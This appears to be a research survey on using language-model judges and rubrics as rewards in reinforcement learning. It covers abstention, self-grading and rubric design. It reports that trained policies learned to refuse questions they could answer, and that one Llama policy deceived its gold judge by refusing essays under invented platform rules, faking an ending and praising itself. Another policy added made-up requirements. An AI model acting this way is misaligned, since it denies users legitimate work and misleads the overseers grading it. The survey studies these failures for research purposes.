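| 37% | 56% | 2% | never | 61% | 98% |

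Training with the judge at its default threshold leads the policy to guess. Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 test questions when trained with this judge and 11 when trained with the answer key. Researchers who want the policy to abstain therefore need a stricter judge. J is similar at the loosest threshold (0.38) and the strictest (0.42), but the resulting policies behave in opposite ways.

If the judge's errors were random, abstaining would be the best choice on every question at the strictest threshold. But the real judge accepted some kinds of answer more readily than others, and the policy learned to keep giving those, in particular the capitals of present-day countries.

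### Errors about single answers stay with those answers

A lenient judge rewards some wrong answers, and the policy memorises them. On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the policy trained against it 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points.

Yue and Vance confirmed this with an artificial grader that accepted a fixed but arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After training, the grader accepted more than 80% of the policy's wrong answers to training questions, so the policy had learned which mistakes were rewarded. On new questions, the grader accepted 35% to 36% of wrong answers, the same as chance, because the rewarded mistakes followed no rule that the policy could apply elsewhere.

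Correct verdicts transferred almost as poorly. To measure this, the researchers compared the trained policies with a baseline. They sampled 32 answers to each test question from the untrained policy and had it abstain where the samples agreed least, as often as the trained policy did. On a scale where a perfect score is 100, policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this baseline, and those trained with Claude Sonnet scored 0.3 above it. The graders' knowledge corrected only about one answer in a hundred on new questions.

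This result probably depends on the task. A method that solves one algebra problem may solve many others, but learning the capital of a country doesn't help a policy recall the author of a novel. Yue and Vance also used a strong penalty that kept each policy close to the untrained model. Their result is therefore weak evidence of how much a policy can learn from a judge on math problems.

### Twelve verdicts and the capitals of former states

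Errors that follow a recognisable pattern transferred much more readily. Of the 750 training questions from PopQA, which covers well-known people, places and works, 17 asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered 12 of these correctly before training, but the Qwen judge rejected 11 of those answers at its strictest threshold.

The judge could recognize these capitals. It gave a probability of 0.96 that "Rome" was correct for the Roman Republic, but the threshold was above 0.98. After training, Llama answered "I don't know" for 98% of the 187 former-state capitals it could name before, though none of them had appeared in training. It still named nearly all the present-day capitals.

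To test whether the twelve verdicts caused this, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed copy of its rejections. They used the more lenient threshold, at which the judge accepts as many answers as the key does, and changed only the twelve verdicts by hand. Llama refused 5% of the unseen former capitals when the grader accepted all twelve answers and 90% when it rejected them. They trained three policies in each condition, and refusals ranged from 0% to 13% in the first and from 79% to 100% in the second.

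The way GRPO calculates advantages helps explain how so few questions can have such a large effect. Suppose that seven of eight outputs answer "Rome" and one says "I don't know". The abstention gets an advantage of −2.65 if the grader accepts "Rome" and +2.65 if the grader rejects it. Each training question came up about five times, so the twelve questions supplied roughly 490 of the run's 30,720 outputs, and all of these pushed the model in the same direction on the same kind of question.

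The policy also distinguished between former and present-day states more sharply than its judge did. Another judge, OLMo-2-13B, rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The policy trained with it refused to answer 89% of the questions about capitals of former states and only 5% of those about present-day capitals.

Llama could still name most of the capitals. When Yue and Vance prevented the policies trained with strict judges from producing "I don't know", Llama gave the right answer for 95% of the former capitals that had previously received that response.

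Strictness accounts for part of the loss. Yue and Vance also trained policies with an answer key that rejected correct answers at random, often enough to produce the same overall rate of abstention. With random rejections at the strictest threshold, Llama abstained on about half of the questions about former capitals. At the threshold matched to the key, policies lost only 4% to 5% of these questions with random rejections, compared with 42% with the Qwen judge and 38% with the Mistral judge. Two other judges led to losses of 3% and 7% there, and single runs with the Qwen judge ranged from 10% to 68%. A moderately strict judge therefore doesn't always cause a large loss.

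### Why ordinary checks miss the loss

Neither the overall abstention rate nor the average score would reveal that a policy had stopped answering a whole category of questions. In the experiment with twelve verdicts, policies that refused 5% of questions about former capitals abstained on 8% of ordinary test questions and scored 74.1 on average. Those that refused 90% abstained on 6% and scored 71.4. Only 11 of the 750 test questions asked for a former capital that Llama knew, so refusing all of them would lower the score by 0.7 points.

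A panel of judges didn't prevent the loss. Yue and Vance used the majority vote of five judges, set to be as strict as a single judge at its strictest threshold. The panel separated right answers from wrong ones better than its members did, but it still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers, and the policies refused 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the former capitals they knew. The judges' errors were correlated, as in Kohli's audit. When one judge rejected a correct PopQA answer, at least two of three others usually rejected it too. A looser panel rejected only two to four of the twelve, but Yue and Vance didn't train with it.

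Categories other than former capitals were also affected. Yue and Vance tested the saved policies on 2,569 new questions, including some that asked which country a place is in. Llama policies trained with strict judges refused 83% of these country questions, which the untrained model had almost always answered correctly. Policies trained with random rejections of the same strictness refused 42%, and those trained with the answer key refused 3%.

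An incomplete answer key can also make a policy abstain too much. On another dataset, NQ-open, the key rejected more than a third of correct answers because it accepted only a few short forms. The rejections weren't limited to one kind of question, and the policies began to abstain in general. Llama abstained on 70% of new questions, and four of six Qwen runs ended up answering "I don't know" to every question.

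Yue and Vance recommend that, before training, researchers have the judge score the answers on which the untrained policy is most consistent and count the rejections by kind of question. With strict judges, this count gave a fairly accurate ranking of which kinds Llama would later refuse. But the result depends on how the questions are grouped. Capital questions as a whole had the lowest rejection rate of ten kinds because most of them concerned familiar countries, and that average hid the rejections on questions about the former states.

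Another option is to leave the judge at its default threshold and raise the reward for "I don't know". Yue and Vance raised it to 0.85 and stopped dividing advantages by the standard deviation, because that division would have cancelled the change within many groups. The policies then showed no special reluctance about former capitals, but they made more mistakes. The Qwen policy answered 33% of test questions wrongly when trained with the Qwen judge, compared with 16% when trained with the answer key and the same reward for "I don't know".

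All of these findings come from policies with 7 or 8 billion parameters answering short factual questions. Yue and Vance tried one other task, which concerned refusals, and found that the judges' rejections didn't concentrate on particular categories, so it's unclear how often the problem occurs elsewhere.

### Using the judge's probability as the reward

A strict threshold discards most of the information in the judge's probability, since 0.96 and 0.10 both become a reward of 0. If the probability itself were the reward, "Rome" would receive 0.96, well above the 0.5 for abstaining. Using the probability as the reward only works if it is accurate, and the judges in the abstention experiments scored wrong answers too highly.

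Agnihotri and Kapoor used the corrected probabilities from their judge directly as rewards. On fixed answers, about 100 labels were enough for the correction, roughly a tenth of the number they used for the training runs. The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, and the judge, with about 26 billion parameters, never saw the answer key. After 100 steps on ordinary mathematics problems, the policies scored as follows on MATH-500:

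| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge built on the same base model | 75.5% |
| Judge with corrected probabilities | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The random-reward run is especially useful because of the dispute over gains from random rewards in Qwen models. Here, random rewards added only 0.6 points, so most of the improvement came from the judge. The difference between the two judges could be due to chance. Agnihotri and Kapoor applied the same correction to both judges, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the correction helped.

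The judge did less well on hard problems. The researchers selected 1,758 problems that the policy solved at most three times in eight attempts and trained it on them for 50 steps. The policy reached 74.1% with the judge and 75.3% with the answer key. That gap could also be chance, since each reward had only one run, but accuracy on the training problems was higher with the answer key too.

The gap is real, and overconfidence is a plausible reason for it. On the hard problems, correct answers received an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, a difference of 0.32, compared with 1 when the answer key set the rewards. Agnihotri and Kapoor's version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the smaller difference directly weakened the training signal. The labelled answers used for the correction came from problems of mixed difficulty. They suggest repeating the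 correction with about 100 labelled answers to hard problems, but they haven't tested this in training.

A judge can also add information when all eight answers to a problem are wrong and the answer key can't distinguish between them. Agnihotri and Kapoor asked the judge to find the first error in each of these failed solutions, then gave half credit for the steps before it. If the first error is in step 7 of 10, the solution earns half of 6/10, or 0.3.

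To test whether the judge found real errors, the policy restarted 800 failed solutions from different points. It succeeded 13.3% of the time when it restarted just before the step that the judge had flagged, and 6.9% when it restarted just after. For a random step, the two rates were almost the same. The policy reached 75.7% with the answer key and partial credit together, and 75.3% with the key alone, a difference too small to show that the partial credit helped.

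### When a policy grades itself

A policy might not need a grader on factual questions if the grader's knowledge adds so little. Yue and Vance tested this by sampling 32 answers to each training question from the untrained policy. If at least 20 samples agreed, they treated that answer as correct. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know". They took these votes only once.

This method scored 0.2 points below the real answer key on average across six combinations of policy and dataset. The policies refused only about 10% of the former capitals they had known. But matching the key is a weak result in this task, because the policies learned little from the key that applied to new questions. Claude Sonnet scored 2.0 points higher than the vote, and a small judge with access to the key scored 3.1 points higher.

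The method also depends on how well agreement predicts correctness. For Qwen on TriviaQA, one of the three datasets, answers with 20 to 25 matching samples were right only 47% of the time, and the policy trained with this method scored 3.4 points below the one trained with the answer key. Requiring 27 matching samples removed the gap, but the method still needs some labelled questions to find the right number.

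He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, reached a much less favourable conclusion about self-grading. They studied rewards based on a model's confidence or on agreement among its own samples, and with every method, performance rose and then fell. They also showed mathematically that such rewards strengthen the model's existing preferences, which helps when its most likely answers are right and harms it when they are wrong.

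Early gains can occur even when most of the votes are wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were. The policy's mistakes varied so much that most wrong answers didn't match the wrong majority answer and correctly received a reward of 0. As training makes the answers more alike, more wrong answers match the majority and are rewarded. In one long run that Gupta and Joshi describe, reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising. Even the most stable settings collapsed by about 1,000 steps.

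The two sets of results are compatible because the votes worked differently. In the majority-vote methods that He and colleagues describe, the policy being trained supplies the votes, so it can raise its reward by giving the same answer more often. Suppose it gives the same wrong answer to a question 45% of the time and the right answer 35%. The wrong answer wins the vote and is rewarded, so it becomes more common and wins the next vote by a larger margin. Under the rule from Yue and Vance, 45% falls short of the required 20 out of 32, so only abstaining earns a reward, and later agreement can't change this because the votes are fixed.

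Fixed votes can still be wrong, and Zhu and Kang's experiments showed that training on a policy's own mistakes does lasting damage. Fixed votes work like an ordinary answer key, but a frozen scoring model still has to judge new outputs, and freezing it doesn't necessarily prevent hacking. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a frozen copy of the policy scored answers by confidence, and the policy began to exploit it after about 100 steps. A scorer that changed with the policy remained stable for all 150 steps of its run.

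Yue and Vance also used shorter training runs, a strong penalty for moving away from the untrained model, and a reward for abstaining. Any of these may have helped to prevent collapse, and comparing the two papers can't separate their effects. He et al. found that small datasets also prevented collapse, even when the model's initial preferences were all wrong. They recommend self-generated rewards mainly for brief training on a small set of questions.

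Average accuracy can hide damage from self-grading. Gupta and Joshi report that, across three models trained on self-generated rewards, 21.6% of problems went from solved to unsolved and only 0.7% went the other way, while average accuracy stayed level or rose. They also describe a partial remedy, supplying correct labels for some problems. Labeling 20% of the problems prevented collapse when researchers chose them deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

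## Training with critics on open-ended tasks

Essays and medical advice have no answer key, so researchers usually rely on a gold judge, which is kept out of training, to detect reward hacking. This fails when the gold judge overrates the same outputs as the training judge.

### Judges that reason before they score

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge is harder to exploit if it reasons before giving a score. Their gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 responses on a scale of 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict those scores. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to give the score directly. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion parameters, learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and scores, and were then trained further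 with GRPO. The trained judges then supplied the rewards for policies based on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B.

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up hacking it. Most reached the maximum reward of 9, while their scores from the gold judge rose at first and then fell. A larger judge delayed the fall and raised the peak but didn't prevent the hacking. A penalty for drifting from the original model didn't prevent it either, at any of four weights from 0.001 to 0.1.

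The reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters seemed to solve the problem. The gold scores of policies trained with them rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then quickly. Only the smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, produced policies whose gold scores eventually declined.

When Liu and colleagues read the Llama policy's outputs, they found it was deceiving the gold judge. In one example, a user asked for a 350-word essay on the habits a person should change to become successful. The policy refused, claiming that platform rules forbade it to write essays. It then wrote a marker that made the response appear to end there, praised its own refusal, and made up a rule that banned exactly what the user had requested. The gold judge treated the rule as real and gave the refusal a 9. The policy used the same strategy throughout the 100 or so outputs the researchers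 inspected. Self-praise has also appeared in developers' training runs.

The researchers had already instructed the judge to treat any output crafted to win a high score as very poor. They tried several stricter versions of the instructions, some with rules aimed at this pattern, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

The strategy also worked on a different judge and task. On the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, between DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2% and o3 at 92.4%. It scored 39.1% on hard prompts, mostly about software and mathematics. Another Llama policy, which trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts. In its outputs, this policy added made-up requirements to the user's request, which its own answer met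 but the other answer often didn't.

The Qwen policies didn't reach such scores on the benchmark. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so the result is only weak evidence that one strategy can fool judges from different developers.

### Similar judges, opposite results

The judges' agreement with the gold judge didn't predict which policies would get high gold scores. The table gives agreement on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce:

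| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies' gold scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fall |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Fall |
| 4B, reasoning, GRPO only | 85.1 | Fall |
| 8B, reasoning, GRPO only | 86.0 | Fall |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation and then GRPO | 85.9 | Rise |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation and then GRPO | 89.3 | Rise |

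The judge with the highest agreement led to reward hacking. The two 4B reasoning judges differed in agreement by less than a point, but one produced policies with high gold scores and the other produced policies with low ones. Only the judges that had imitated the gold judge's reasoning produced policies with high gold scores.

One possible explanation is that these judges copied the gold judge's weaknesses along with its standards, so a policy that learned to fool them could also fool the gold judge. In that case, the high gold scores reflect how closely the judges resembled the gold judge, and provide little evidence on whether reasoning makes a judge better for training policies.

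The gold judge gave higher scores to policies trained with judges that reasoned at greater length. Liu and colleagues' best 8B judge wrote an average of 982 tokens of reasoning. Policies trained with versions that wrote about 200 and 43 tokens scored lower on average, and hacking was most severe with the 43-token version. An ordinary Qwen3-4B reasoning judge, not trained on the gold judge's labels, improved the policies only slightly.

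Training with reasoning judges takes a lot of compute. In one study, each policy was trained on 32 GPUs while the judge ran on another 32, and 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, or roughly 7,700 GPU-hours. Comparing outputs in pairs took about six times as long, because eight outputs form 28 pairs.

### Wrong verdicts on a rubric

A rubric makes it easier to see what a judge got wrong, because a stronger judge can check each criterion separately. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses, but its grades did not affect the reward.

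Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria, with 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives. The strong judge agreed on 92.1%, with 4.8% false positives and 3.2% false negatives. These error figures are shares of all verdicts, so J can't be calculated from them alone.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. Under the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Policies with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak medical judge at a similar rate.

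The 65% covers only newly credited criteria, and mistakes naturally make up more of these as real improvement slows, so it doesn't mean that most of the policy's total reward was false. On HealthBench, which uses doctor-written criteria and a different judge, the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 before training to 0.293 at step 200. It then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.316 by step 450.

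Liu and colleagues also used GPT-OSS-120B, as their gold judge, and their Llama policy learned to deceive it. That deception rose sharply only after 700 or more steps, and the medical runs here lasted about 475, so the strong judge's error rate might not have stayed stable in a longer run.

### Three ways a judge gives false credit

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 false credits into three types. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted a response that met only some of them. For the toddler with a fever, the criterion might ask for a dose and how often to repeat it, and the judge might accept a response that gives only the dose.

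In another 34.6%, the judge credited something the response only implied. For example, it might take advice to watch the child closely as a warning about when to seek urgent care. In the remaining 29.4%, the judge accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic instead of the specific claim, such as a passing reference to paracetamol instead of a dose.

The weak judge gave about seven times as much false credit as the strong one, but the proportions of each type of error were nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. The policies therefore don't seem to have relied on one newly discovered trick. They may have written more text that loosely matched the criteria, giving each judge more chances to make its usual mistakes.

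Splitting multi-part criteria might prevent some errors of the first type, but it would do little to prevent the other two types, which depend on how strictly the judge reads.

### A stopping signal that needs no second judge

Running three leading models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sampled ten responses to each of 300 test questions. They then calculated how likely the policy was to write those same responses with and without the rubric in the prompt. The self-internalization gap is the average difference per token:

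$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left[\frac{\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, C)}{|y|}\right]$$

Here *x* is the question, *C* is the rubric, *y* is a response written with the rubric in view, and |*y*| is its length in tokens. The gap is normally negative. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same kind of response without the rubric as it would with the rubric.

Under the weak judges, the gap stopped closing in the middle of training, at about the time the panel's scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising. Within each of the four main runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97.

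The practical benefit was small in these runs. For three policy sizes with the weak medical judge, stopping at the gap's best value would have lost at most 0.13 points of panel reward out of 100, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at the highest training reward. The gap also can't be used to detect a flaw in the rubric, because its target is a set of responses written to satisfy that rubric.

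### Correct verdicts can still reward worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for harm caused by an incomplete rubric rather than by wrong verdicts. They had the panel compare responses from before and after training with the strong medical judge. The panel preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

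On scales from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Responses nearly tripled in length. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that rewarded a response for including something, and less than 9% went to criteria about errors or other things to avoid.

The 78.4% probably overstates the general problem. Judges working without a rubric were told to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate response, which favoured the untrained model's style. On HealthBench prompts, the panel's majority preferred the untrained model in about 57% of the cases where neither comparison ended in a tie, and the average overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. Each training setup also had only one run.

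Gunjal and colleagues' instructions to the model that wrote their rubrics show how such an imbalance can arise. The instructions define an essential criterion as one whose omission invalidates the response. But in a weighted sum, a response to the fever question that omits the warning signs still scores (0.7 + 0.3)/2.0 = 0.50. Gunjal and colleagues also suggest that the model make conciseness an optional criterion where brevity matters. With their weights, including one more essential fact would then add over three times as much to the score as staying brief.

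### Changing how the criteria add up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* blames the weighted sum more than missing criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes experiments that trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and then tested it on separate criteria written by doctors. These ask whether the response gets the main decision right, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly. The researchers also measured rubric coverage, the score on HealthBench's more detailed criteria for each question. They varied how the criteria combined into a reward:

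| Reward | Doctors' separate criteria | Rubric coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with a lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

In the grouped version, a response earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. If the warning signs and the dose formed one group in the fever rubric, a response that omitted either would lose all 1.7 points. A failure clause also cancels the group's credit if the response makes a specified mistake, such as delaying urgent care.

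The researchers could see the problem with the weighted sum before training the model. They edited its answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Recommending an unnecessary and risky test barely changed it. When the same criteria were grouped, naming an item without discussing it no longer raised the reward.

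Making the answers 42% shorter barely helped, so length alone doesn't explain the decline. The best method recovered only 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost in ordinary rubric training. Its policy still wrote about 9,800 characters per answer, up from 3,000 before training, because material that satisfied another group still earned a reward. The weighted sum therefore explains part of the damage, and the missing penalties that Mahmoud and colleagues describe may explain much of the rest. In science, changing only how the criteria were combined recovered at most 3.2 of the 11.2 points lost.

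### Dropping criteria at random

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut every time the policy uses it. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) left out a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. The judge scored all outputs in a group with the same shortened rubric, so GRPO could still compare them, and the method needed no extra judge calls.

They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, as the gold judge. The test questions came from benchmarks outside the training data. These are the gold scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy:

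| Subject and method | Best score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine, half of the criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, half of the criteria dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

With dropout, the science policy's score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without it. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given a score of 67.5%, ten points above the dropout run's later average. Finding that peak requires occasionally checking the policy with a gold judge, or perhaps using a signal such as the self-internalization gap.

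The mathematics suggests why dropout can't remove the problem entirely. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropping criteria at random only rescales an output's average advantage and adds noise with variance

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

where *f* is the share of criteria dropped, *w<sub>k</sub>* is a criterion's weight, and *δ<sub>k</sub>* is the difference between the output's mark on that criterion and the group's average mark. For a given advantage, the noise is greatest when a single heavily weighted criterion provides most of it. Yang and colleagues suggest that this slows the learning of shortcuts aimed at one criterion, but they present the idea as intuition only. A shortcut still pays on average, so the policy can still learn it.

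Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria state the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, the requirement is removed only one time in eight. Grouping similar criteria and dropping each group together removes it about half of the time. This raised the later gold scores by another 0.8 to 2.8 points in six comparisons.

The 2.8-point gain came from the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, the only case with two runs of each method. Two identical runs of ordinary dropout averaged 26.2% and 23.1%, and the comparison used the lower one. Across all four runs, the gain from dropping similar criteria together shrinks to about 0.9 points. Most of the medical differences are no larger than the gap between those two identical runs, although the 7-point science gain is harder to attribute to chance.

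They also tested an opposite approach, which puts more weight on the criteria that best distinguish the outputs in a group. It averaged 27.0% in medicine, compared with 28.2% for the ordinary rubric, but this difference could also be due to chance.

### Writing new criteria during training

Dropout doesn't change the rubric's wording, so it can't add a missing penalty. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, added criteria during training by comparing pairs of responses to find errors or strengths that the rubric missed. On AlpacaEval, GPQA and Arena-Hard, their policies scored up to 8 percentage points higher than policies trained only on human-written rubrics. GPQA has an answer key, but language models judge the other two benchmarks, and the deceptive Llama policies scored high on a later version of Arena-Hard.

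Other methods focus on penalties. Chen and colleagues describe DR Tulu, a research assistant whose developers kept generating negative criteria as new forms of hacking appeared. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses a model to review groups of responses along with their scores. The reviewer looks for flaws that are more common in the higher-scored responses, such as padding or formulaic openings, and turns them into negative criteria. This method searches directly for features that are rewarded by mistake, but it depends on the reviewer identifying them as flaws.

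*MetaRubric* (2026) also adapts the rubric to the policy's responses, and its reward includes support for the response's content. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs the rubric before training starts, arguing that remedies applied during training leave the rubric's defects in place. Early repair can prevent foreseeable problems, but revising the rubric during training can respond to behaviour that nobody anticipated.

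Neither approach helps if the judge can't apply the new criterion. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the gold judge gave deceptive outputs high scores despite having an explicit rule against them. Developers can also test code by running it, but essays have no equivalent test. StitchCUDA, which Chen and colleagues also describe, pairs rubric rewards with such a test, so a superficial answer that doesn't work gets no reward.

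### Checklists and more accurate reward models

Checklists have better evidence behind them than most changes to a rubric, because one experiment used the same judge with and without them. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) generated a checklist for each of 130,000 user instructions. Qwen2.5-72B scored responses on every item from 0 to 100, and programs helped check exact requirements such as the number of commas. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B to prefer the higher-scoring response in each pair.

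Early policies sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. The researchers therefore gave every checklist an extra item, with the maximum weight, that required a direct answer without unnecessary material.

The results depended on the kind of benchmark. InFoBench and FollowBench test detailed instructions, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval test general assistance. The last two columns use versions of the scores that adjust for style or length:

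| Source of the preferences | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 78.1 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 48.4 | 37.1 |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 83.5 | 70.4 | 46.4 | 38.1 |

Training with the checklist worked better than training with the same judge's overall scores on all four benchmarks. It also beat training with either reward model at following detailed instructions, even though the reward models were more accurate on most of RewardBench. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, for example, Skywork was right 98.1% of the time and the checklist 88.5%. But training with Skywork produced the better policy for general assistance, so the paper's title is too broad.

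The experiment doesn't test whether checklists resist reward hacking over a long training run. The researchers sampled and scored all the response pairs before training with direct preference optimization, which learns from fixed pairs. The policy therefore couldn't find a weakness in the judge and exploit it in later outputs. The scoring alone took 92 hours on eight GPUs with 25 scores per item, or 40 hours with five.

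### What a gold judge can establish

Most of the evidence for these remedies depends on a gold judge or a benchmark with a language-model judge. Yang and colleagues argue that a constant bias in the gold judge can't explain their results, because shifting every score equally couldn't make the gold score fall while the training judge's score rises. They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out a bias that changes with the policy's outputs. The deceptive refusals reveal such a bias, since the gold judge's weakness hardly mattered until a policy learned to write them.

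A falling gold score is better evidence than a rising one. Training pushes the policy to exploit the training judge's weaknesses, and exploiting any weakness that the gold judge shares raises both scores. A rise in the gold score may therefore mean that the policy has improved or only that it is exploiting shared weaknesses. A fall probably reflects a real problem, unless the gold judge has a strong bias of its own, such as towards short answers.

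The choice of gold judge can reverse the conclusion. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges that were not shown a rubric compared science answers from before and after ordinary rubric training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the answers from before training in 1.2% of pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred them in 90.3%. The result in medicine is more convincing because both judges preferred the answers from before training, in 65.7% and 93.6% of pairs respectively.

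A panel of models from several developers reduces dependence on one model's preferences. Mahmoud and colleagues counted a credit as false only when all three panel members rejected it. Their error rates are probably too low, because a response that fooled even one member didn't count as an error.

People can catch errors that all the judges miss. Liu and colleagues found the invented rules by reading outputs, after the gold scores had suggested a large improvement. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against more than 3,000 marks by experts in each subject and found about as much agreement as experts usually have with each other. But the responses in that check came from GPT-4 models that hadn't trained against these judges, so the check doesn't measure how well the panel would detect outputs that a policy had learned to write to deceive a judge.

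## Learning from written critiques

On the fever rubric from the first section, a response that leaves out the dose scores 0.65. The score doesn't show what is missing, and GRPO turns it into a single advantage for the whole response, including the correct warning signs. A written critique can point out that the response gives no dose and should add one based on the child's weight. A critique can also help when every output in a group fails, since equal rewards give GRPO no learning signal.

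Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who present the Critique-GRPO method in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, give an idealised estimate of how much critiques could shorten the search for a correct solution. Suppose a solution has ten steps with five options at each. A policy that learns only whether the complete solution is right may have to search through 5¹⁰ solutions, or almost 10 million. If a critique identifies the first wrong step, the policy can fix one step at a time and needs at most about 50 tries. If the critique also supplies the correction, about ten tries are enough.

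This estimate assumes that every critique is right and that the policy always follows it. In practice, a critique can be wrong, the policy can fail to act on a correct one, and the improvement can disappear when no critique is available. If a critic correctly diagnoses 80% of failed answers and the policy fixes 60% of those, only 48% of the failures yield a corrected answer to train on. Even after that training, the policy may not produce the corrected answers without a critique.

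### Whether models can use good feedback

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can act on high-quality feedback. When a model answered a question incorrectly, GPT-4.1 mini wrote feedback. GPT-4.1 mini had access to the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution. A filter masked the final answer in the feedback, and the first model then tried again, for up to ten rounds.

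The feedback clearly helped. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, Llama-4-Maverick eventually solved 73.3%, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answers were wrong. On GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, it reached 96.5%, up 10.6 points from the roughly 86% it reached when told only "wrong". A question counted as solved once any attempt was right, so a model that never repeated an answer would solve every four-option question by its fourth attempt. But the models often repeated the same one or two options.

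All the models still levelled off below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the feedback. On AIME, even the best were 15 to 25 points short. Jiang and colleagues used o4-mini to classify the remaining failures of two versions of Claude 3.7. In 62.8% to 100% of them, depending on the task, the feedback was clear and correct but Claude had not followed it. Two human annotators agreed with 96% of the labels in a sample. The 100% figures are based on few cases, since few AIME problems remained unsolved.

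The researchers found no link between these failures and the model's confidence, its familiarity with the subject or the number of reasoning steps. Sampling 25 answers and discarding those already tried helped, but didn't close the gap.

These models were from 2025 and had not been trained on the task, so the limit may not be permanent. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts improved the second attempt, which came after a critique. Tayal and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Klissarov and colleagues on improving how models learn from language feedback within a conversation.

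Zhang and colleagues found an extreme case of the same problem in a smaller model. After training with GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B still failed all four attempts at 29% of its training questions. They gave it one of three kinds of critique on these questions and asked it to revise its answers:

| Critique | Revisions that were right | Questions corrected |
|---|---|---|
| "The generated solution is incorrect" | 2.1% | 7.1% |
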